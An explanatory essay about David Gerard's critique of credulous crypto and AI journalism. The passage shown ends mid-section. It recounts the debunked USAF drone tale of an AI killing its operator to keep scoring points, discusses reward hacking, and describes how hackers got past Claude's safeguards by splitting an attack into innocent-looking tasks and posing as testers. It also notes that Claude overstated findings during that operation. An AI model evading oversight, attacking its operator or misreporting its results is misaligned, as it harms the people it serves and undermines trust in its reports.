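# David Gerard's criticism of credulous tech journalism about AI

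## Who is David Gerard, and what did he say was wrong with reporting on crypto?

David Gerard is an Australian systems administrator, Wikipedia editor and author who became known as a critic of cryptocurrency and now writes mainly against the AI industry. Much of his criticism is about technology reporters. He argues that they turn company announcements, boasts about what a product can do and warnings of AI doom into stories without checking them, and that they treated crypto the same way a few years earlier. Such coverage is usually called credulous because it repeats an interested party's claims as fact.

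Gerard is from Perth, Western Australia, and lives in London. On his author page, he describes a day job running Unix systems, in which he follows new technologies and warns his employer off "the bad ones". He has also worked as a music journalist. He has edited Wikipedia since 2004 and was an administrator for most of that time, one of the volunteers who can lock pages and block other editors. He gave up that role in July 2025, after other editors opened a recall petition against him.

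Gerard is known mainly for two books about crypto. A cryptocurrency is digital money with no central issuer, whose transactions are recorded on a shared ledger called a blockchain. *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) criticized bitcoin for its energy use and the number of exchanges that hackers had robbed, and disputed claims that it had done away with the misconduct of ordinary banks or helped people out of poverty. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review work they admire, counted the book among the "most prominent and needed sceptical voices" on crypto. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered Facebook's attempt to launch its own currency. Gerard also ran a crypto news blog. The only crypto he declared owning was six Dogecoins, a joke currency, which he lost when he reinstalled the laptop they were on.

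Gerard and the journalist Amy Castor later started Pivot to AI, a site, podcast and video channel critical of the AI industry. In 1/200's *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, a podcast interview from September 2026, he presented AI as the crypto promoters' next scheme and insisted that the story was about finance and economics more than technology. He had viewed crypto journalism that way for years.

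### Who pays for crypto news

The crypto market crashed in 2018, and two years later the promotional money was running out. In a February 2020 blog post, *Critical journalism in the crypto ice age*, Gerard described the industry's trade press, which often depends for money on the industry it covers, as circling "a dwindling pool of promotional cash". He wrote that CoinDesk relied on conferences and on promoting the other properties of its owner, Digital Currency Group, while Decrypt relied on funding from Consensys, a blockchain software company. Breaker Mag had closed when its backer, SingularDTV, stopped paying. Below these publications he saw only "an infinite sea of crappy crypto shill blogs".

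Gerard argued that journalism costs money, and that nobody in crypto will pay for journalism that so much as "admits the possibility of rocking the boat". When money gets scarce, he said, publishers put pressure on their newsrooms. He was hearing of more and more writers who had quit in disgust because their bosses told them to stop criticising crypto, even on plain matters of fact, and to "be more positive". He took this to mean they should run press releases unedited.

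Gerard blamed credulous stories on the news business rather than on reporters. He said that all the publications he had named employed excellent writers, some of them friends whose work he followed avidly.

Gerard made a partial exception for The Block. He called its people "massive coiners" who were keen to promote crypto as a whole, but he thought the site's incentives were right because readers paid for it by subscription. As evidence, he said it visibly annoyed the right people. Otherwise, the only decently funded critical coverage of crypto came from the mainstream financial press, whose paywalls worked because its customers had money. He pointed to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, and also to the Guardian, which was doing well without a paywall. He suspected that direct payment by readers was "the least-unviable model" for journalism in general.

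The post is weak evidence in places, since Gerard named none of the writers who had quit and declined to give numbers for The Block. He also had a stake in the model he recommended, because the same post asks readers to support him on the subscription site Patreon, which he said covered his expenses and beer money. But he wrote for several of these outlets and knew their staff, so he was well placed to hear the gossip. Later events could also test his argument, which implies that a publication that depends on sponsors will give way when one objects.

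Lauren Watson's *The Lessons of Crypto Media* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how CoinDesk's owner had an article taken down after a sponsor complained. In November 2024 the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun bought an artwork made of a banana taped to a wall for about six million dollars, then ate the banana at a press event in Hong Kong. The CoinDesk reporter Callan Quinn wrote about this and Sun's similar past stunts. Sun's company, Tron, was due to sponsor a conference for Bullish, the exchange operator that owned CoinDesk. Tron complained, and Bullish ordered the article taken down. The editors protested in writing, without success. A few weeks later Bullish dismissed the three top editors, and Quinn resigned. CoinDesk's chief executive said the dismissals were a planned layoff unconnected to the article.

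That is close to what Gerard had described, but CoinDesk's record before the banana episode does not fit his account well. He had written that the site had "always been full of uncritical boosterism", but in 2022 its reporters broke the story that led the crypto exchange FTX to declare bankruptcy. They had also published unflattering coverage of CoinDesk's owner, Digital Currency Group, whose properties Gerard had accused the site of promoting. The crash that followed the FTX story helped force Digital Currency Group to sell CoinDesk. Throughout this time, CoinDesk depended on a small pool of industry sponsors. Michael Casey, a former Wall Street Journal reporter who had joined the site by 2017, told CJR, "I think that's what condemned us." The funding argument seems to identify where such a newsroom will eventually fail, but it is a much poorer guide to whether a particular story is true.

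### Wikipedia's remedy

In January 2020, Gerard explained how Wikipedia's editors dealt with the crypto press in *Cryptos and bitcoins and blockchains, oh no!*, an article for The Signpost, a newspaper by and for those editors. The 2017 price bubble had brought many promoters to the encyclopedia, some of whom hired public relations firms to plant articles. The editors responded with special sanctions, under which promotional editing could lead to a ban from the topic or a year's ban from the site. They also adopted a working rule that articles on crypto could be based on the mainstream press or peer-reviewed academic work, but not on crypto blogs or crypto news sites.

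The rule was unwritten, but regular editors enforced it, and articles with weaker sources seldom survived a deletion debate. Gerard's reason for it was that crypto news sites "look like specialist trade press" but advocate for the coins their people hold. He wrote that many took payment for coverage and that nearly all would reprint any press release containing the word "blockchain". He thought the matter serious because people trust what they read on Wikipedia, and investors in an almost unregulated market can lose everything.

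Gerard also complains in the article about wording, a problem that has little to do with funding. Vendors were selling "enterprise blockchain" to companies as a better kind of database. According to Gerard, their press releases did not distinguish "actually does" from "could hypothetically", and there was still no real-world system in which the blockchain part did anything. A statement about what a product might do one day can be honest, but a reporter who drops the "might" turns it into a false claim about what the product does now, even without pressure from a sponsor.

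Gerard admitted that he was arguing against his own interest. He earned some money as a crypto journalist, often from sites that the rule excluded, and he thought his articles there were good. But he argued that a fact too minor for the mainstream press or a journal was probably too minor for Wikipedia. That policy is sensible for an encyclopedia, which doesn't need to report news quickly. It would serve ordinary readers less well, because anyone who had followed it strictly in 2022 would have ignored CoinDesk's reporting on FTX until a mainstream paper took up the story.

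A rule of this kind also gives considerable power to the people who decide which publications count as reliable. In 2024 the blogger tracingwoodgrains published *Reliable Sources*, a very long attack on how Gerard had used that power across Wikipedia. By the blogger's count, Gerard had made more than fifty thousand edits removing lines that cited sources Wikipedia deemed unreliable, sometimes editing dozens of articles in a few minutes with little regard for what the lines said. The central charge is that he judged publications by whether he agreed with them. On RationalWiki, a site that debunks and mocks pseudoscience, he had written of the Huffington Post that "The truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he defended it as a perfectly normal news organisation. He praised the LGBT news site PinkNews as highly reliable after another editor had listed several false stories, one of which the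 site retracted only when its subject, a Scottish politician, took legal steps. Gerard's view was that the allegations of malpractice against it had not checked out. But he urged "extreme caution" with the libertarian magazine Reason, which Wikipedia accepts as reliable, because of back issues nearly fifty years old.

Another episode in the essay is more awkward for a critic of journalists. Gerard is a long-standing opponent of the rationalists, a community that grew up around the website LessWrong and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could destroy humanity. Gerard was a regular on LessWrong from 2010 to 2014. When a New York Times reporter was writing about Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known writers, Gerard sent the reporter a lot of material. After the article came out in 2021, he worked to keep criticism of it off Alexander's Wikipedia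 page, arguing that none of it came from reliable sources. Wikipedia's editors voted to ban him from editing articles about Alexander.

The blogger, tracingwoodgrains, is hostile to Gerard, picked the examples, and admits to having rationalist friends and not being neutral. Asked for comment, Gerard replied that he could not see this as "any sort of productive use of my time". One reader objected that the essay played down the ties between LessWrong and a far-right internet movement, which Gerard had insisted on in his editing. Still, the quotations come from public records, and Wikipedia's own editors decided on the ban. Together, the quotations and the ban are decent evidence that Gerard's ratings of political and cultural publications followed his sympathies, at least some of the time.

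The crypto rule is easier to defend, because Gerard was helping to exclude outlets that paid him. Even the blogger says little in crypto's favor, but points out that a bitcoin cost around $6 when Gerard began mocking it in 2011 and $50,000 when the essay appeared. That rise has no bearing on whether the press releases were accurate, though it would be a strong objection to investment advice.

### The New York Times guide

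Gerard never fully trusted mainstream newspapers. Around 2011, he mocked Wikipedia on LessWrong for treating them as reliable sources, writing that "anyone who's ever been quoted in one will laugh hysterically in horror" at the idea. Tracingwoodgrains found the comment in the site's archive. By 2020, Gerard was recommending mainstream newspapers as the safe alternative to the crypto press, but in 2022 he joined a public attack on the most prominent of them.

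On 20 March 2022 the New York Times published a 14,000-word guide to crypto by its technology reporter Kevin Roose. It filled a section of the Sunday print edition. Roose promised a "sober, dispassionate explanation of what crypto actually is". Input's *The New York Times crypto explainer was a biased puff piece* quoted a tweet in which he called himself "neither pro-crypto nor anti-crypto" and in favour of understanding it. He expected boosters to quibble and committed opponents to find him too generous.

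The opponents responded five days later, on 25 March, when the software engineer Molly White announced that around fifteen researchers and critics had annotated Roose's text. White (2022), in *The Edited Latecomer's Guide to Crypto*, called the original "a thinly-veiled advertisement for cryptocurrency" with little sign of fact-checking. She wrote that it repeated the advocates' arguments uncritically, and that Roose appeared to have consulted no experts, nor anyone with "a less-than-rosy view on crypto". The Cape Breton Spectator's *An explainer explained* (2022) guessed that the comments might be longer than the guide itself.

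Gerard was one of twelve named annotators, along with Castor and the technology writer Ed Zitron; others stayed anonymous. The verdict in the introduction is White's, and the annotators signed their comments individually. A thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *What is here is dangerous and repulsive to us* (2022), preserves a few of these comments. White wrote "WHAT" in response to Roose's comparison of the new crypto fortunes to the discovery of oil in the Middle East, and an anonymous contributor added that oil is a real resource, while crypto only moves money from newcomers to earlier holders. Roose also said that understanding crypto mattered especially for the "naturally skeptical". Neil Turkewitz objected that the phrase made scepticism sound like a temperament, when it might be the result of thinking. Some of the thread's readers learned a lot from the exercise. One wanted less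 snark and no anonymous comments, and another pointed out that the Times columnist Ezra Klein had interviewed a leading critic of crypto about two weeks after the guide appeared, so the paper hardly had a single position on the subject.

Gerard's funding argument doesn't easily explain this episode. The New York Times sells subscriptions, and no crypto company could tell its editors to be more positive. If White's description of the guide is right, a reporter with every incentive that Gerard had recommended in 2020 still wrote the kind of article that Gerard blamed on sponsors. The article must have had another cause, and White's introduction suggests that Roose had taken his account of crypto from people who believed in it.

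Lack of expertise can do the same damage. CJR noted that reporters who come to crypto from ordinary financial journalism can miss the jokes and overestimate what coins are worth. When Donald Trump launched a coin in early 2025, news organisations first valued it at anywhere from twenty to seventy billion dollars. They were using fully diluted valuation, which multiplies the latest price by the number of coins that could ever exist, including those nobody has yet sold. White thought that publishing such a number amounted to malpractice, and that the spread alone "should have been a sign to these reporters that the numbers aren't real".

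## What does he say goes wrong when the press covers AI?

In June 2023, with crypto quiet, Gerard and Amy Castor tried writing about AI instead. In *Crypto collapse?* (Castor and Gerard, 2023), they called AI "the same grift", often run by the same people. They wrote that its big risk, as with cryptocurrency, was gullible people facing "lying grifters and their enablers in the press".

Castor and Gerard listed investors and executives who had moved from crypto to AI, to show that the same people were involved in both. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had published and then deleted a glowing profile of FTX's founder, now promoted AI on its home page. Paradigm, a crypto investor, had widened its focus to include AI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also had a cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, which scans its users' eyes. The list shows where investors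 expected the next profits, but it is weak evidence about whether AI works, because investors chase good technologies as well as bad ones. Castor and Gerard allowed that "the tech itself is interesting and does things". Gerard had not granted that much to enterprise blockchain in 2020.

Castor and Gerard described ChatGPT as a hugely enlarged autocomplete that strings together likely words, whether or not they are true. People see a mind in it anyway, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after a simple chatbot from 1966. A professor at Texas A&M University asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and gave the students zero when it answered that it might have. Two lawyers relied on it for court briefs, and it made up the precedents. Nothing in the article suggests that a newspaper had told the professor or the lawyers to trust ChatGPT. Castor and Gerard relied on press reports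 for both cases, citing Rolling Stone for the professor and the New York Times for the lawyers. Their main evidence against the press was a story that had broken two days earlier.

### The rogue drone

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. One of the nearly seventy speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, summarised his talk in a few paragraphs of *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the murderous computer system in the Terminator films.

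According to their summary, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites and missed out on them when the operator refused a strike, so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

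On 1 June, Vice ran the story under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The Slashdot discussion thread *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* (2023) preserves the original opening, which presents the test as something Hamilton had "revealed". Insider and Fox News published similar headlines. Channel 4 News reported that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

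Vice corrected the article three times by the next morning. At 8:37 that evening, it put quotation marks around "Kills" and made clear that nobody had died. At 12:55 a.m. it added the Air Force's denial that any such simulation had taken place. At 7:30 a.m. it added a statement from the society that Hamilton "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton now said, "We've never run that experiment", but added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

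Castor and Gerard concluded that "none of this ever happened", and the evidence supports them. They quoted Edouard Harris, who works on AI safety and said he knew the team behind the scenario. Harris had explained on Twitter that the scenario was a prepared story and that nobody had trained a model. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact could not establish where outside the military the thought experiment came from. Channel 4 News had no access to the military's internal records either, but noted that the only source for the simulation had withdrawn his account.

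Vice asked Hamilton's unit, the 96th Test Wing, for comment but published before getting an answer. It also heard from the society, which was still describing a "simulated test". Waiting overnight for the Air Force's reply would have been enough to stop the story.

A phone call to someone who builds drones would probably also have cast doubt on the story that an AI drone attacked its operator in a test. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* reports that its writer spent several hours speaking to experts in defence and AI, all of whom were "very sceptical". Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, explained that engineers guard against this sort of fault by adding a second computer, programmed in the old-fashioned way, that can cut off the first if it does something strange.

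A careful reader could also have noticed that the story lacked basic details. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of simulation it was, which AI program had gone wrong or whether it belonged to a government project. One Slashdot commenter called the story made up and asked how the drone could score points after killing the operator if it needed his approval to strike.

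The coverage was clearly credulous, but Hamilton hardly fits Castor and Gerard's thesis about "lying grifters". He had the right job title and no product to sell, and his story embarrassed his own service. Reporters usually have good reason to believe a source like that. Their mistake was treating a second-hand summary of his talk as confirmation that the test had happened. Gerard had blamed bad crypto news on a different problem, commercial pressure.

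Other journalists quickly exposed the mistake. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* listed Jalopnik among the outlets that had picked up the story. By 5 June, Tuquero (2023) had traced an Instagram video back to Hamilton's talk and rated the video's claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*. The corrections may not have reached everyone who saw the headline.

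### What the drone story leaves open

Castor and Gerard also wrote that reporters believed Hamilton because an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time that March, warning of AI doom, had left the press "fully primed". They quoted no reporter who had read the article and no drone story that mentioned it. The corrected version of Vice's article quotes Altman and discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that consumes everything to make paperclips, but it doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

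A more likely influence is a warning from earlier in the week of the drone story, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the danger of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone ‘killed’ its human operator during tests* (2023) opened with the statement, and Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) mentioned it at the end. This gives some support to the broader idea that one frightening story about AI makes the next easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that the statement made anyone careless.

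They also thought the scenario absurd on its face and asked, "Why would you program your AI that way in the first place?" But a designer can cause such behaviour without meaning to. The writer Cory Doctorow, who was as scornful of the drone story as they were, described how in Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*. He explained reward hacking, in which a system maximises its score by cheating. His example was a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that someone had programmed to avoid collisions. Its only collision sensor was on the front, so it learned to drive backwards and bash into the furniture.

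Some Slashdot commenters believed the simulated test had taken place and tried to fix the drone's scoring, which turned out to be hard. One proposed 100 points for destroying a target, 50 for getting the operator's approval and 100 for being refused, with heavy penalties for killing the operator. Another warned that a drone rewarded for obedience would flag every grain of dust as a target and collect points each time the operator said no. Under the proposed scheme, the drone would earn 100 points per grain.

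The Roomba shows that a badly chosen score can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but not that a drone would work out that its operator stood in its way and plan to remove him, which would take a much more capable system. Hamilton's story was invented, so it isn't evidence that a drone would do this either. Still, Castor and Gerard's question isn't evidence that bad goals are harmless.

### Doom claims as marketing

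Castor and Gerard thought that warnings of AI doom helped to sell AI. They mockingly summarized Altman's pitch as saying that his product was so impressive it could "destroy humanity", so people should give him money and "a regulatory moat", meaning rules to keep competitors out. Doctorow made much the same argument on Pluralistic, using the critic Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts. He compared it to accusations that Facebook controlled people's minds, which helped the company persuade advertisers that its ads worked. Similarly, an army might well want to buy a drone clever enough to outwit its operator, even though the drone would be dangerous.

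They also complained that the media loved to present Altman as a boy genius who learned to code at eight, though they quoted no example. CNN (2023) described him as perhaps the leading face of the new AI products, which shows he was prominent but not that reporters were in awe of him.

Their account of Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is less accurate than their account of the drone. They wrote that Altman had called his own "autocomplete system" a risk to the survival of the human race. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the exchange is more guarded. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that "superhuman machine intelligence" was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him about his biggest nightmare.

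Altman talked about jobs in his answer and called GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry's methods, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". The statement Blumenthal read out was about machines that did not yet exist. Gerard had criticised blockchain vendors for blurring what a product does with what it might do, and here he and Castor made the same criticism of Altman.

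The suspicion about a moat is more reasonable. Altman asked for an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. He told the senators that the licensing was meant for future systems and should exempt small companies, researchers and open-source developers. Such a rule could slow a larger rival just as it was catching up, though it would not protect OpenAI from small firms. Castor and Gerard added that, around the same time, Altman was threatening to pull OpenAI out of Europe if regulators there did not do as he wished. The testimony also earned him goodwill. Senator Richard Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them", and Blumenthal called Altman "very constructive".

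But the witnesses' business interests were a poor guide to what they wanted from Congress. Marcus supported licensing too, though he was critical of the industry's sales pitch. He told the senators that human-level AI was not close "despite all of the media hype", and asked why anyone should trust companies with so much money at stake. IBM, which sells AI, opposed creating a new agency.

Castor and Gerard applied their argument about money most directly to the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word call, signed by the heads of AI companies, for the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They traced its funding through the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that promoted it, to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that provided about 90% of the center's money. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and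 his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also made money from Asana, a company that Altman had largely funded. Castor and Gerard concluded that the letter came from "the same small group of tech funders", who wanted the public to worry about science fiction instead of the damage their businesses were doing.

Castor and Gerard inferred a motive from the funding, and then treated the motive as a reason to dismiss the warning. But a motive for making a claim does not make it false. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, and sometimes the vaccine does work. A good reporter would mention the funding and then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the funders. Even the motive is doubtful here, because Altman's investment in Moskovitz's company gave him no obvious control over Moskovitz's donations. Castor and Gerard offered no evidence that anyone had told the Center what to say.

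People with no AI to sell also give these warnings. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told the BBC that week that the military should not have AI powers at all, which would lose the industry a very rich customer. Castor and Gerard themselves reported that Yudkowsky had proposed air strikes on foreign data centres that run unregulated AI models. They accused him of seeking donations for his research institute, but they also called him "completely sincere".

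His sincerity does not refute the idea of criti-hype, because an honest warning can still help a company by making its product sound powerful. But the idea only explains who benefits from a warning, not whether the warning is true.

Castor and Gerard made a better argument from Altman's own behaviour, suggesting that if he believed what he said, the obvious course was to shut OpenAI down. Altman had addressed a similar point before the senators. He said that releasing imperfect systems gave people and governments time to understand them, whereas building a very powerful one in secret and releasing it all at once "would not go well". This position is coherent, but also convenient for someone with a product to release. Altman testified that he owned no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive can want power or reputation as much as money.

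Castor and Gerard's direct argument against the danger was about what AI can do. They accepted that an AI takeover was "not impossible", but thought the technology was not "within a million miles of that". The systems built since 2023 have made that claim much harder to defend. Tracing who paid for the Statement on AI Risk could not have settled whether they were right. It would also be unfair to dismiss their own article because it opens by asking readers who enjoy attacks on crypto and AI to send them money.

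## Have the claims he told reporters to distrust held up?

In October 2024 the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian interviewed Gerard for an episode called *The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work with David Gerard (#NotAllAI)*. Stilgherrian chose the title, which includes an exception in its hashtag. They tried out NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into a synthetic podcast, and discussed why the AI utopia that companies were promising would not happen. The episode notes link to a trial that supports a mild version of the title's claim. Amazon had tested AI summaries for Australia's corporate regulator that year, and reviewers scored the human summaries at 81% and the AI summaries at 47%.

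Gerard wrote in February 2026 on his crypto blog, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, that "AI is still Crypto 2". That month he also returned to Stilgherrian's podcast for the episode *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*. Its notes link to the Wall Street Journal's account of a vending machine that an AI model ran in the paper's newsroom. The machine lost hundreds of dollars and gave away a PlayStation. B.J. Mendelson, another podcaster who interviewed Gerard, summarised the AI bubble as a scam funded by venture capitalists, like crypto. By September 2026, according to the host's summary on 1/200, Gerard was arguing that large language models were not a viable industry and that the bubble had to burst. He expected insiders to try to sell their worthless shares first, and the damage to go beyond a recession.

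"AI doesn't work" and "AI companies can't make money" are different claims, since a product can work well and still lose money. It's unclear from the hosts' summaries whether Gerard changed his mind about the technology. He had been writing about the money since 2023, so he may only have changed his emphasis.

In November 2025, Pivot to AI also disputed a report about Chinese hackers and mocked reporters for their coverage of an AI song on a music chart.

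### The Chinese hackers

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that spies had used its AI model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers split it into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be testing defences for a security firm.

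The claim that attracted the most attention was that AI had done 80–90% of the work. It isn't obvious what this is a percentage of. Anthropic's full report gave timings for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, people did roughly 1% to 14% of the work in these examples. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the trade news site CyberScoop (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that directed Claude, and that humans had built it. Counting that labour would raise the human share, though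 Anthropic didn't estimate by how much.

Klein also told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because a person had to check Claude's results before it went on to the next step. Anthropic had explained in its report that checking was needed because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work.

Three days after the announcement, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) nevertheless credited Anthropic with discovering the first "fully automated cyberattack". The article opened by imagining Chinese spies tampering with an American water system in a few clicks, and quoted no one expressing doubt about the report. It quoted Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, warning defenders to be ready, but left out a remark she had written two days before the article appeared,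 which CyberScoop quoted: "We still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". This coverage was credulous, and it went further than Anthropic itself, which had a commercial interest in the story.

Other outlets were more careful. Fortune (2025) attributed the 80–90% figure to Anthropic and mentioned the company's doubts about full autonomy. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* quoted Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender, who said Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence. The BBC also said that security firms and AI companies both gain from talk of AI hackers. CyberScoop took a sceptical angle but misreported Anthropic's claim. Its opening sentence said Anthropic claimed the hackers had breached at least thirty organisations, when the company had claimed about thirty targets and a handful of breaches.

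Zugec and others most wanted to see indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as the tools and computers the attackers used. Other organisations can use them to check whether the same people have attacked them. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that investigators usually publish these indicators, and that Anthropic hadn't. Klein said the company was sharing them privately with partners. That may have helped the partners, but everyone else had to take Anthropic's word.

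The link to China was also hard to check from outside. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, a list of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and hackers who worked office hours and seemed to take a Chinese holiday off. He said he could not disclose everything. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they wanted the publicity.

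Some critics doubted that the attack was possible. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, said in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) that he refused to believe attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Murray and Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, disputed the report's importance more than its truth. Like Tentler, Murray had doubts about reliability, but he thought the basic story unsurprising because much of the work in a break-in resembles the programming that Claude Code does every day. Beaumont stressed that the hackers had used familiar tools, which existing defences could detect.

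Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", in a post quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database preserves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta built competing models. Anthropic did use the occasion for a sales pitch, arguing that Claude's abilities made it crucial for defence, but it also admitted that spies had talked their way past its safeguards. The day after the announcement, it corrected the attack's peak speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands in total, often several per second, so any reporter who had already printed the first figure had greatly overstated the speed.

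Later evidence makes this kind of attack easier to believe and Tentler's disbelief much harder to defend. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Use AI to Automate and Conceal Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in its public record of AI incidents, summarises Google's finding that Chinese hackers were using AI to automate intrusions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers further misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. But the people who complained about missing evidence were right, and these later cases can't confirm who attacked the thirty organisations in 2025 or how much of the work Claude did.

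### The country song

In the second story, "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song released under the name Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. This story didn't depend on an announcement from an AI company. Good Morning America's *What to know about the AI-generated country song* (2025) named the chart correctly and said the song had "made history". Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025) warned artists of all kinds that AI was "already cranking out country hits".

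The chart counts paid downloads from shops such as iTunes, and few people still buy music that way. Neon Music put the song's winning total at about 2,500 downloads. Sales this low weren't new. Billboard's *Country Update* (2024) reported that a twenty-year-old Tim McGraw song re-entered the same chart at number three with 3,000 sales, helped by a 69-cent price on iTunes. That week's most popular country song sold 4,000 downloads, but Americans streamed it 21.5 million times.

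Newswav's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now* noted that while Breaking Rust led the download chart, the human singer Morgan Wallen led Hot Country Songs, the main country chart. Axios correctly reported that the most-downloaded country song in America came from AI, but was wrong to call it a hit. Reporters had made a similar mistake that January when they valued Donald Trump's coin.

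Other journalists quickly spotted the problem with this claim too. Creative Collaboration's *Fact check* (2025), published the same day as the Axios article, reported dozens of headlines and viral posts about an AI song topping the country charts. Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, called the feat less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100, Billboard's chart for all genres.

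Even so, Billboard had found at least six songs by AI artists, or made with AI's help, on its various charts, as Moderelli (2025) reported in *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart*. Some listeners begged Breaking Rust to go on tour, apparently unaware that the act had no human performer. A small audience was paying for machine-made music and enjoying it, which counts against the claim that AI just doesn't work.

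### Scaled-up autocomplete

Castor and Gerard's technical premise in 2023 was that language models are scaled-up autocomplete and that there was no reason to expect them to improve much. "Autocomplete" is a fair description of the first stage of training, in which developers have a model predict the next piece of a text. But training a model this way sets no obvious limit on what it can learn. A system that reliably predicts what follows "347 × 29 =" must have some way of multiplying. Developers also train models further by rewarding successful answers, and give them tools. Whether the models would keep improving had to be tested by experiment.

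Some claims about mathematics have clearly held up. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the new problems in plain English and solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's own graders, not the company, marked Google's answers.

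There is a similar example in software security. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, had found one in SQLite, a database program that phones and web browsers use. The usual automated tests had missed it. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they heard about it, before the flaw reached an official release.

Other work is more relevant to the argument about hackers. Many companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their software, and CyberScoop reported that in 2025 an AI tool from the startup XBOW topped the leaderboards at firms that run these bounty programs. Researchers at New York University built a framework similar to the Chinese hackers' and used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. A bounty hunter has an easier job than a spy, who must also get through a company's network and steal its data, but both results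 came from outside the companies that make the leading models.

The premise has failed as a forecast. Within about two years of Castor and Gerard's article, language models had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics and were finding flaws in widely used software. A reporter who followed their advice on this point would have missed a major technology story.

Their complaint that models make things up has held up better. Claude made up findings when Chinese hackers used it in 2025, and the newsroom vending machine was a comic failure. Made-up answers do less harm in mathematics and hacking, because a proof checker rejects a bad proof and a false password doesn't work, but newspaper readers usually have no such test.

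### When danger costs money

Castor and Gerard read the AI companies' warnings as advertising. If the warnings were only advertising, a company should be willing to talk about danger but reluctant to lose sales over it. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a tool that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave a small group of partners access but held back a general release, citing the risk of misuse in an election year.

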